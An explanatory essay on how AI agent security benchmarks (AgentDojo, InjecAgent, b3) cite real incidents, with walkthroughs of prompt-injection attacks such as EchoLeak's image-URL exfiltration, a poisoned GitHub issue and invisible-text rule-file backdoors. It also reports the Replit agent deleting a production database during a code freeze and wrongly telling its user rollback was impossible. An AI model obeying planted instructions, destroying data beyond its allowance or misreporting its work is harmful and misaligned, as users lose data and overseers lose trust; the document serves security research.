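# Using real-world incidents to justify threat scenarios in AI agent security benchmarks, and the limits of that evidence

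## Agents, benchmarks and what counts as an incident

A security benchmark for AI agents is a set of simulated situations that researchers use to measure how often an agent does harm when someone tries to make it do so. The people who build a benchmark choose its threats. To show that those threats matter outside the laboratory, they often cite news stories, security advisories and company statements about incidents in which agents went wrong. An "incident" can be an attack that only researchers have carried out or an event in which a company lost its data, and the two do not justify the same conclusions.

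### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop. The program turns a user's request into a context, which is all the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model returns a message, a request to use a tool, or both. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model finishes or the program reaches its step limit. The model keeps no memory between calls, so whatever influences its choice has to be in the context.

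Much of that text comes from strangers. An agent that summarizes an inbox reads whatever people send to it, and language models have no dependable way to separate instructions from the material they are meant to process. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent as a user would and tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will read while working for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the agent, which acts with the victim's permissions. Bazinska and colleagues call such weaknesses insecure features rather than bugs, because following instructions in ordinary language is also what makes the models useful.

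### What a benchmark measures

A threat scenario is a simulated situation with four parts: an agent, a task, a hazard or attacker, and a test for harm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets its scenarios in an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write. After the run, code inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the attacker succeeded. *AgentDojo* uses code instead of a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

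Each case pairs a user task with an attacker goal, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 cases. The four settings together have 629. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. In 2024, attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding an injection detector reduced this to 8%. The benchmark also runs each user task without an attack, because an agent that refuses to do anything would otherwise look perfectly secure. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a set of more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs on 13 models from six providers.

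*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist on a health app, and one of the "reviews" is an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books it. GPT-4 drafted the cases from a list of tools that other researchers had outlined, and the team corrected the drafts by hand; about 30% of the drafted attacker instructions lacked details that the tool needed. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the planted text was preceded by a stock line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

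Both benchmarks use invented attacks, and the dentist review is not taken from a known incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as general among agent benchmarks. Nine of InjecAgent's 62 attacker instructions aim at financial harm, so about 15% of its cases concern money, regardless of what share of real attackers want money. Adding ten more bank transfers that agents readily make would have raised the success rate without any change in the danger to users.

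A simple product shows what is missing. For a threat that involves an attacker,

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success.

A benchmark estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, and only for attacks like the ones it includes. It doesn't measure how often attackers try or how much harm a successful attack does, so reviewers, vendors and buyers ask for real incidents.

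There is still a good case for testing invented attacks, because testers who wait for criminals to use an attack first will always be late. One of the attacker goals in AgentDojo, published in 2024, was to get an office agent to send a security code from its user's account to an outsider. A year later, researchers disclosed an email attack on a real office assistant that worked in a similar way.

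### Five kinds of event

A hypothetical assistant that reads and sends a company's email has a *vulnerability* if it follows instructions in incoming mail, whether or not anybody knows. If a researcher emails a test account and the assistant forwards a dummy file, that is a *demonstrated attack*, because the method works on a real product but harms no one. A criminal who sends the same email to a real company makes an *attempt*, even if the spam filter catches it. If the assistant prepares a message with the customer list attached and an employee notices just before approving it, that is a *near miss*, which could also happen without a criminal if the assistant misunderstood a task. *Realized harm* begins when the list reaches someone who should not have it.

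People who collect such events define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". Wang and colleagues also count demonstrations on shipped products as incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of public reports, includes demonstrations but labels harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence. The same demonstration can therefore be an incident in one count and a hazard in another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls this choice "level of risk materialization" and treats it as one of seven that the designer of a reporting system has to make.

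The phrase "in the wild" also needs care. It means that someone observed the event outside research, but an author may use it for attempts, successful attacks or harm.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found a way to make it leak this data. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the team had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product.

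Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker emails an employee instructions that read like normal business requests, which gets them past Microsoft's injection filter. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. It follows the planted text and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request carries the details out through a Microsoft service that the security settings trusted. Aim Labs, which found the vulnerability, says on its own *EchoLeak* page that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked and that the default configuration had very likely left organizations at risk.

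Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim need not click on anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, described Copilot to Goldman as scanning email in the background, but Reddy and Gujral assume a user who at least occasionally asks it something, and Kumar and colleagues place the retrieval inside a conversation that the user started. This condition is easily met, since employees have Copilot to ask it things. Still, a scenario in which the agent leaks data without anyone using it would be different.

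Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its servers that month. Aim published its findings on June 11. The flaw is listed in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records.

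No customer harm from the vulnerability has been documented. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before customers felt any impact. The entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from three days after publication, which lists exploitation as "none". But a victim would have had little to notice. The planted text could instruct Copilot not to mention the email, and the most a user might have seen was something like a broken image. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, and the reassurance rests largely on Microsoft's word.

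Reddy and Gujral's full title calls EchoLeak the "first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit". Their text describes a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", but also a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm. These descriptions are consistent if "real-world" refers to the product, but someone who knows only the title could easily conclude that a company lost data. EchoLeak is also "first" only in a narrow sense, because its advance was removing the click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on the same Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that needed the victim to click a link. The developer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

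### The Replit deletion

The other case involved no attacker. Replit is a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an application with it. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the company's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

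By SaaStr's own account, the live (production) database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It could reach live data because the application used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realized. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

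Masad also confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The victim and the vendor therefore agree on the central fact, and many incident reports lack such agreement.

The finer details are less certain. According to SaaStr's page, Lemkin warned eleven times in capital letters against changes during the freeze. In The Register's story, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the remark about eleven warnings follows a description of a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created. A benchmark scenario that included eleven ignored warnings would be relying on the less certain version of events. The agent's messages to Lemkin attributed the deletion to panic, but that explanation deserves even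 less weight because it is text generated by the same model that had just been wrong about the rollback.

The Replit deletion may also not belong in a *security* benchmark. Bazinska and colleagues define security as an adversary's ability to exploit an agent, and treat reliability as part of broader safety. On that definition, the deletion was not a security incident, even though SaaStr temporarily lost its data. The attack success rates in AgentDojo and InjecAgent would not capture a failure like this either.

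### Five claims an incident might support

Someone who cites an incident to support a scenario may be making any of five claims. The table lists them from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most. A claim need not depend on the ones before it, since a threat can matter for the next model without ever having hurt anyone.

| Claim | Evidence needed | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
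|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is possible | One working case on a real product | Supported | Supported |
| It has happened | A real party that suffered harm | Not documented | Supported |
| It is common | A count of events and a count of chances for them to occur | Not supported | Not supported |
| It is costly | A measured loss | Not supported | Weakly supported |
| It will matter for the next model | A new test, or a cause that newer models share | Not settled | Not settled by the report |

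EchoLeak is excellent evidence that data can be stolen this way, because Aim attacked a widely used product with its defenses switched on, which is a much harder test than a simulated inbox. It is not evidence that criminals do steal data this way. The Replit deletion shows that a failure of its kind can happen and has happened, but it was an accident, so citing it to support a scenario with an attacker would be a mistake.

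Neither case can show that a threat is common. Turning a count into a rate requires an exposure denominator, which is the number of agents, runs or hours in which the event could have happened. The news story about a deletion would be the same whether it happened once in a thousand coding sessions or once in a hundred million. A common weakness also doesn't mean that attacks are common. Willison's dozen products are good evidence that the weakness is widespread, and so is ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration in 2025 against OpenAI's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public campaign against victims in the ShadowLeak case either.

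A severity score is poor evidence of what an incident cost. Two official bodies scored the flaw differently, at 9.3 and 7.5, and both scores rate only how bad it could be. SaaStr did suffer a loss, but Lemkin recovered the data, and neither SaaStr's account nor Fortune's gives a figure for the time and disruption. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can do expensive damage than that this one did.

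A benchmark's users usually care most about the claim about the next model, but a report of a past event is weak evidence for it because products change. Microsoft closed the EchoLeak route, yet GCVE (2025) lists another Copilot flaw from October 2025 that, like EchoLeak, involved command injection and had no known exploitation. This suggests that the broad type of weakness outlived the repair, but it does not show how a newer model would respond to a planted email. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published application, so the same accident is less likely there. Other companies may still let an agent's test work touch live data, and researchers have to run a newer model to find out whether it would notice in time. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit situation, current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs.

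## Citing reports for scenarios already written: the b3 benchmark

The simplest way to tie a benchmark to real events is to write the scenarios first and then look for reports that resemble them. Bazinska and colleagues did this for b3, the "backbone breaker benchmark", which the security company Lakera built with the UK AI Security Institute and released in October 2025. The backbone is the language model inside an agent, and b3 compares models by how easily an attacker's text can misdirect them. An appendix to the paper lists web pages about real-world threats that the team says match the scenarios.

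### Threat snapshots

A model keeps no memory between calls, so a tester can copy everything the model would receive in one call and study that call alone. Bazinska and colleagues call such a copy, together with a planned attack, a *threat snapshot*. It describes the agent, the point the agent has reached in its work and the full context the model would receive. It also specifies the type of attack, where the attacker's text enters the context and a rule that scores the model's response from 0 to 1.

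In the Trippy Planner scenario, a travel assistant has read several web pages and is writing a seven-day plan for a trip to Armenia. The attacker controls one of the pages and wants the plan to include a link to a malicious payment site. The benchmark adds the attack to that page, calls the model and checks how much of the link appears in the answer.

This is simpler than simulating a whole agent, as AgentDojo does, and it separates the model's weaknesses from those of the software around it. But it leaves out what happens before and after the call. The score does not reflect how likely the assistant was to find the poisoned page, which Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not reflect whether the traveler would have paid.

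Each application comes in three versions. The first has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with few security rules. The second has a stricter prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless material in the context. The third uses the weaker prompt again but asks the model to judge its own response. According to the benchmark's public code page, Inspect Evals' *b3*, a response the judge rejects scores zero. The ten applications therefore give 30 snapshots.

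### How the team chose ten applications

The team started from a classification of attacks that it wrote for the benchmark. Each attack has a *vector*, which is how it reaches the model, and an *objective*, which is what the attacker wants. The vector is either direct or indirect, as in prompt injection, and indirect vectors include text planted in a tool's description. The two vectors and six objectives form a grid of twelve cells, and the ten applications fall into it as follows.

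| Objective | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (stealing data) | Cycling Coach: system prompt; Thingularity: list of tools | OmniChat Desktop: chat history; Clause AI: confidential data |
| Content injection | – | Trippy Planner: phishing link; Curs-ed CodeReview: malicious code |
| Decision and behavior manipulation | – | PortfolioIQ Advisor: favorable investment advice |
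| Denial of service | – | MindfulChat: talks only about Winnie-the-Pooh |
| System and tool compromise | CorpConnect Messenger: unauthorized email | – |
| Content policy bypass | Solace AI: profanity | – |

The ten applications cover both vectors and all six objectives, as the paper says, but only seven of the twelve combinations of vector and objective. Some of the gaps may not matter much, since a user who sabotages a private chat mostly harms themselves. The lack of a test for indirect system and tool compromise is more serious, because that category would include a web page that gets an agent to run a destructive command. OmniChat Desktop tests whether planted text can trigger a tool, but only to steal data.

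### From 194,331 attacks to 210

Lakera turned the applications into a game called Gandalf: Agent Breaker. The team recruited 947 players and randomly assigned each to one of seven models. Players saw a description of the application and the attacker's goal, typed an attack and received a score from 0 to 100. A score above 75 unlocked the next level, and a leaderboard encouraged competition. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or about 6%, succeeded.

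Only 210 of these attacks went into the test. The team ran the successful ones again on all seven models and kept the seven with the highest average scores for each application and level. Each application therefore has 21 attacks. A model faces all 21 in each of the three versions, five times over, which comes to 3,150 attempts across the benchmark. The result is a plain average:

vulnerability score = average over the 30 snapshots of (average attack score in that snapshot).

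A model that scored 0.8 on the three versions of one application and 0.2 on everything else would get 0.26 overall, whether the weak application was the one that swears at its user or the one that leaks legal documents.

The revised paper covers 34 models, up from 31 in the first version. With step-by-step reasoning on, Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59, where lower is better. These scores are for strong attacks, since the 210 attacks averaged 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for those in the public dataset. Their strength is an advantage over AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which fit their attacks to fixed templates. But the players were attacking invented companies in a game, so their 194,331 attempts don't measure how often anyone attacks a real one.

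### What the references are

The appendix has 29 links to 28 different pages. Seven of them lead to embracethered.com, a blog where Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote *Trust No AI*, publishes demonstrations of attacks on commercial AI products. These posts can be good evidence that a product is vulnerable, but they also reflect what Rehberger chose to investigate.

Five links to other sites, cited for four of the applications, show how much the references differ. The table sorts them by what they report. They are a small selection, so the proportions may not hold for the other 24.

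| Kind of report | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attack on a real product | 2 | Data theft through GitHub; poisoned rule files |
| Criminal tool, with no agent under attack | 1 | Software that alters invoices |
| Harmful chatbot output, with no attacker or a disputed one | 2 | Grok; Gemini |
| Vendor advisory | 0 | – |
| Realized harm from an attack on an agent | 0 | – |

The b3 benchmark cites Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) for Trippy Planner, its travel planner scenario. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. In the public repository, they filed an issue (a bug report that anyone can submit)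 with instructions hidden in it.

The user then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published information from them in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The leak included the fictional user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, the program asks the user to approve each use of a tool, but Invariant Labs noted that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

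The GitHub MCP attack was a demonstration. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls it a proof of concept, and Maple, in *The Dark Side of “Just Hooking Up” AI Agents to GitHub*, wrote that no active attack of this kind was known. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reproduces Invariant Labs' own post, so it is not an independent source.

The travel planner and the GitHub agent both read text posted by strangers, but they have little else in common. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the danger to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An attack on the travel planner needs only the malicious instructions, because the attacker's goal is to get a link into the answer. The defenses differ too. GitHub (2025) later added a scanner that looks for credentials in tool calls involving public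 repositories. It could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it would not stop one from putting a phishing link in a travel plan. Invariant Labs' report would be a better reference for Clause AI or OmniChat Desktop, where the attacker wants private information.

The GitHub attack also took several steps, whereas each b3 scenario tests one. Bazinska and colleagues suggest splitting longer attacks into a chain of snapshots and using the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk. If the scores are treated as probabilities, this is too pessimistic for any single route, because every step has to succeed. The lowest score is an upper bound on the chance of completing that route, and the actual chance is usually smaller, although an attacker may have other routes. For example, two independent steps that each succeed half the time both succeed only a quarter of the time.

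The code reviewer scenario matches its cited report much more closely. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack through rule files, which tell a coding assistant what standards to follow in a project. Developers often share these files publicly. Karliner's team at Pillar Security, an AI security company, wrote a rule file containing malicious instructions in characters that people cannot see but a model can read. When they asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control and did not mention the script in its reply. The team showed the same attack working in GitHub Copilot.

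In b3, Curs-ed CodeReview reads a poisoned rule file that its developers downloaded from a public repository. The attacker wants it to propose code that sends a developer's shell configuration, the settings file for the command line, to an outside server. Unlike the assistant in Karliner's report, this one reviews code instead of writing it, and the malicious code does something slightly different, but the attack works the same way. The report came out seven months before b3, and the application's name is an obvious pun on Cursor, so the report may well have inspired the scenario.

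Even this closely matching case is a demonstration, and Karliner reports no victim. PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor* labels the case an "exercise", while the OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025) describes a vulnerability that researchers discovered. Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the users' responsibility. GitHub also said that users must review what Copilot suggests, but by May 2025 it had added a warning for files with hidden text.

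Solace AI is a mental-health chatbot, and its attacker is a user who tries to make it swear. A program checks the response against a list of profanities and gives full marks when they make up a quarter of the text. It deducts marks for very short responses.

One reference is a CNN story by Morrow and Eadicicco, *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*. It reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting violent and antisemitic messages after the company changed its system to allow more "politically incorrect" answers. On that account, the company's change was the likely cause. Musk instead called the model "too eager to please and easy to manipulate", as quoted in Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025). If Musk was right, users helped to provoke the posts, which would make the case more like an attack.

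The other is Sky News' *Google's AI chatbot Gemini tells user to 'please die'* (2024). Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. If Google is right, no attacker was involved, and the Gemini case falls outside Bazinska and colleagues' definition of security, as the Replit deletion does.

The audience also differs. In b3, the person who reads the profanity deliberately elicited it. The Gemini user was the target of the abuse, and Grok posted in public. A scenario in which a chatbot abused an ordinary user in distress would be closer to the Gemini story, but it would test safety instead of security.

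The messaging agent, CorpConnect Messenger, can send email for a company's employees. In the scenario, an attacker types into the chat to make it send an unauthorized message. The report cited for this scenario, Eftsure's *WARNING*, describes a tool that criminals use to redirect payments. The criminals must already have the passwords to the email accounts they target. The tool searches those accounts for invoices, replaces the bank details and either puts the altered invoice back into the original message or sends it to a list of contacts. Eftsure, which sells protection against payment fraud, says criminals have used the tool in several European countries but gives no figure for losses.

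Of the five reports, this is the only one about active criminals, and it is also the worst match for its scenario. The attackers use their own AI rather than deceiving or hijacking a company's agent, so a model that resisted every attack on CorpConnect Messenger would do nothing to stop the invoice tool. The similarity is that both involve a business email that should not have been sent.

### "Representative" and "exhaustive"

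Bazinska and colleagues believe that their scenarios capture the risks "most relevant to current agentic LLM applications", and they cite their references as further support. They do not say that the attacks are common or costly. Lakera goes further on its website, where it describes each snapshot as "designed after a real-world agent scenario" and says that each selected attack reflects a real-world vulnerability. This may mean only that companies use agents of these kinds, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the attacks have happened. Lakera's *The Enterprise Playbook for Agentic AI Security* traces the snapshots to levels of the Gandalf game.

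The paper also calls the set of scenarios "representative" and says that it exhaustively covers the relevant risks. The references cannot establish either claim. A sample is representative of some larger population, and the references do not define one. The population could be all agents in use, all attacks on them or all the harm they cause, and each would require a different set of scenarios.

People who look for a report to match each of ten existing scenarios will usually find one, especially if they accept any report that shares a broad category with the scenario, as the travel planner's does. But this search won't show them which incidents their scenarios miss. To test whether the set is representative, they would have to start from a collection of incidents and check how many have a matching scenario.

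The classification divides the six objectives into 33 subcategories and is automatically "exhaustive" because each objective includes some form of "other". Ten scenarios with one goal each can test at most ten of the 27 specific subcategories.

Bazinska and colleagues can fairly reply that their case for coverage never depended on the references, because they argue for completeness from their classification. They asked how text can reach a model and what an attacker could want from it, then made sure that every vector and every main objective had at least one scenario. This method can include threats that nobody has reported yet, which a search through past incidents would miss. They also had a practical reason to keep the set small, since each scenario needed strong attacks and the players could make only so many attempts. By the team's count, b3 covers two vectors and six objectives, while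 AgentDojo covers one vector and three objectives, and InjecAgent covers one vector and two objectives.

This reply justifies calling b3 broad. It is a weaker defense of "exhaustive", because the team measured coverage with its own classification and the scenarios leave five of the twelve cells empty. For an individual agent, Bazinska and colleagues themselves recommend a snapshot for every compatible pair of vector and objective. The classification also doesn't measure how much each threat matters. Profanity gets a tenth of the final score because one of the ten applications covers it, and neither the classification nor the references could show that a tenth is the right weight.

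If the argument for coverage depends on the classification, it doesn't need the references. They then serve only to make individual scenarios plausible. The rule-file report does this well for the code reviewer, but the reference to the invoice tool hardly makes the messaging agent scenario more plausible.

### What happens when the scenarios change

The team also checked whether its design choices affected the ranking of models. Combining the scores differently had no effect. The ranking also held up when the team changed the selection of attacks, although attack quality made the most difference.

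To test the choice of scenarios, the team substituted others from the same categories and compared the rankings. One substitute apparently asked for sexual content instead of profanity, since the paper includes a scoring rule for sexual content that it uses only in these experiments. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

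where n is the number of models. It equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The results were 0.75 and 0.57.

The percentiles that Bazinska and colleagues give for these correlations fit a ranking of about seven models, the number used in the game, rather than the full 34. With seven models, a correlation of 0.57 results if six of them each move two places. A random ordering would reach at least 0.57 about one time in ten, and at least 0.75 about one time in thirty. The 0.57 is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold for a different choice of scenarios, even within the same categories. Bazinska and colleagues conclude more confidently that their set "appears sufficiently representative".

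Results for single applications also show that the mix of scenarios affects the rankings. In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning came 13th overall but first on content safety, a category with only one application, Solace AI. It would have ranked higher overall in a benchmark with more scenarios like that one.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that two sets of scenarios agree about which models are more secure. Both sets could leave out the attacks that criminals use.

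### Criteria for a good match

A report and a scenario need to share more than a category, as the travel planner's reference shows. The report supports the scenario well when the two agree on four points.

The *entry point* is where the attacker's text gets in. It matters because a filter on incoming email does nothing about a poisoned rule file. The agent's *authority* is what it can read and what it can do without asking anyone. The GitHub attack works much better against a user who has chosen "Always Allow", so a scenario based on it should specify whether the agent needs approval. The *action* is what the agent does once the attack succeeds, such as adding a link to an answer or sending an email. The *consequence* is who is harmed and what they lose. A b3 snapshot stops at the model's response, so the comparison here has to use the harm that the response would cause.

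| Scenario | Report | Entry point | Authority | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | Poisoned rule files | Same | Similar | Same | Similar |
| Travel planner | Data theft through GitHub | Similar | Different | Different | Different |
| Mental-health chatbot | Gemini's message | No known attacker | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Mental-health chatbot | Grok's posts | Disputed | Different | Similar | Different |
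| Messaging agent | Invoice tool | Different | No agent under attack | Similar | Different |

EchoLeak would come close to a full match with Clause AI, a legal assistant that searches a store of documents, one of which comes from an attacker who wants confidential data. They differ mainly in how the data gets out. Clause AI has tools for sending messages, while EchoLeak relied on an image that loaded automatically. Turning off automatic image loading would block EchoLeak's route, but an agent that can send messages could still leak data.

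## Collecting, checking and labeling incident reports

To find out which incidents a benchmark misses, its authors need a collection of incidents that were not chosen to fit its scenarios. Two research teams published such collections in 2026. In September, Kumar and colleagues released the Agent Incident Registry, which has 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. In November, Wang and colleagues released ROGUE-AI, which rebuilds incidents as experiments. To find incidents to rebuild, they first cataloged 253 that became public between January 2025 and October 2026.

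Building a catalog like these takes six steps:

1. Choose the sources to search, such as news databases and security advisories.
2. Search them in a way that somebody else could repeat.
3. Apply written rules about which events to admit.
4. Merge reports of the same event.
5. Check each event against the fullest account of it.
6. Label what happened, what caused it and whether anyone suffered harm.

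### Where the reports come from

No public source covers every kind of event that matters to a benchmark. The table compares six of the main ones.

| Source | What it contains | How entries get in | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Anyone can submit; editors review | Depends on press coverage and a few submitters |
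| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms | Anyone can submit; editors review | Little technical detail |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Language models sort news stories | Can label a demonstration as harm |
| CVE and GitHub advisories | Security flaws in particular products | Vendors and researchers report flaws | Few accidents, little about victims |
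| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems | The research organization MITRE maintains it | Organized by technique instead of event |
| OWASP's tracker | Exploits and incidents involving agents | Contributors propose entries on GitHub | No separate column for realized harm |

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) work in similar ways, but AIAAIC also accepts controversies, such as a dispute over the images Adobe used to train an image generator. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two as of May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657 entries and AIAAIC had 905. Only six data fields matched, so researchers cannot simply combine the collections.

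Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. Four named people supplied about half of its entries. The Guardian was the most common source of reports, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. The database could easily miss an agent failure that a small software company describes only on its own blog.

The AI Incident Database groups news reports by event. Its *Replit* page lists five reports of the database deletion under one entry, number 1152. The AI Incident Database also covers demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, the subject of a BleepingComputer story filed as *Report 5307*.

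The OECD monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The software then classifies each article about an event separately and gives the event the most common label.

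This process can label a demonstration as an incident. In June 2026 the monitor picked up SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Varonis discovered and Microsoft patched. The summary in the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes what attackers could have stolen but mentions no attack or victim. The automatic explanation still calls the flaw an incident, on the grounds that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited". Another Copilot flaw got the same label in August. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) cites "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm", but the OECD defines an event that offers only a pathway to harm as a hazard.

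The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the news stories in its incident monitor. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) drew the 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it is curated automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, describes product flaws much more precisely. EchoLeak's entry in GCVE lists the affected product and the class of weakness, a failure to neutralize special elements in output that another component uses. It also includes CISA's judgment that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be "total". GitHub publishes similar advisories, mostly for open-source software. The Replit deletion has no obvious place in either, because the agent used access it already had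 and nobody exploited a flaw.

MITRE ATLAS describes how people attack AI systems. Kumar and colleagues group it with frameworks that organize techniques and risks rather than disclosed events. It is therefore more useful for labeling incidents than for finding them.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, keeps a tracker for agents. Each row has a short description of the impact, codes for the type of threat, and links to the vendor, the CVE entry and the discoverer. The table includes both demonstrations and attacks that caused losses, and the descriptions don't always make clear which is which. For example, OWASP writes that manipulated suggestions from the poisoned rule files that Karliner's team demonstrated "injected backdoors, leaked API keys, and introduced logic flaws into production code", but the linked report describes no victim.

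*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses such cases to support its list of the ten main risks for agents. It describes these risks as "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". One of its examples, EchoLeak, has no documented victim.

The tracker's coverage also depends on who contributes to it. In May 2026, ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, proposed three incidents involving cryptocurrency agents and pointed out that the existing entries did not cover such agents. In one incident, an intruder got into the control panel of a trading agent called AIXBT and had it transfer about $106,000. A benchmark author who relied on the tracker before this proposal would have missed that theft.

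### Searching and admitting events

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including incident databases, security advisories, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. According to the project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the team gathered leads by source and never by type of attack. This was a sensible precaution, because searching for a specific attack, such as prompt injection, would mostly return examples of that attack. The search was still not neutral, because several channels specialize in security and the team searched in English.

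The search produced 602 candidates. To enter the registry, a candidate needed at least one source that the team had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. The team could not retrieve a source for another 52 leads, so it listed them separately and left them out of every count. The team preferred vendors, researchers, advisories, courts and regulators as sources. When the original was unavailable, a secondary report could support a record at medium confidence, which happened 30 times.

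The event also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The rules exclude deepfakes, disputes over training data and most cases in which a user merely talks a chatbot into saying something forbidden. They include autonomous physical machines, so 44 of the records concern systems that do not use generative AI.

Wang and colleagues used AI agents for their search. In the first of six rounds, eight agents each followed a written brief covering one area in which people use agents. The other five rounds ran fixed queries and logged the results, so another team can repeat them. Their rule for including an incident was narrower than the registry's. A language-model agent had to take an action through a tool, and that action had to cause harm or achieve an attacker's goal against a victim. Demonstrations on commercial products qualified, but those on research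 prototypes did not.

Because of such rules, the number of entries in a catalog is a poor measure of the size of the problem. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index, has more than 7,000 entries, about 15 times as many as the registry.

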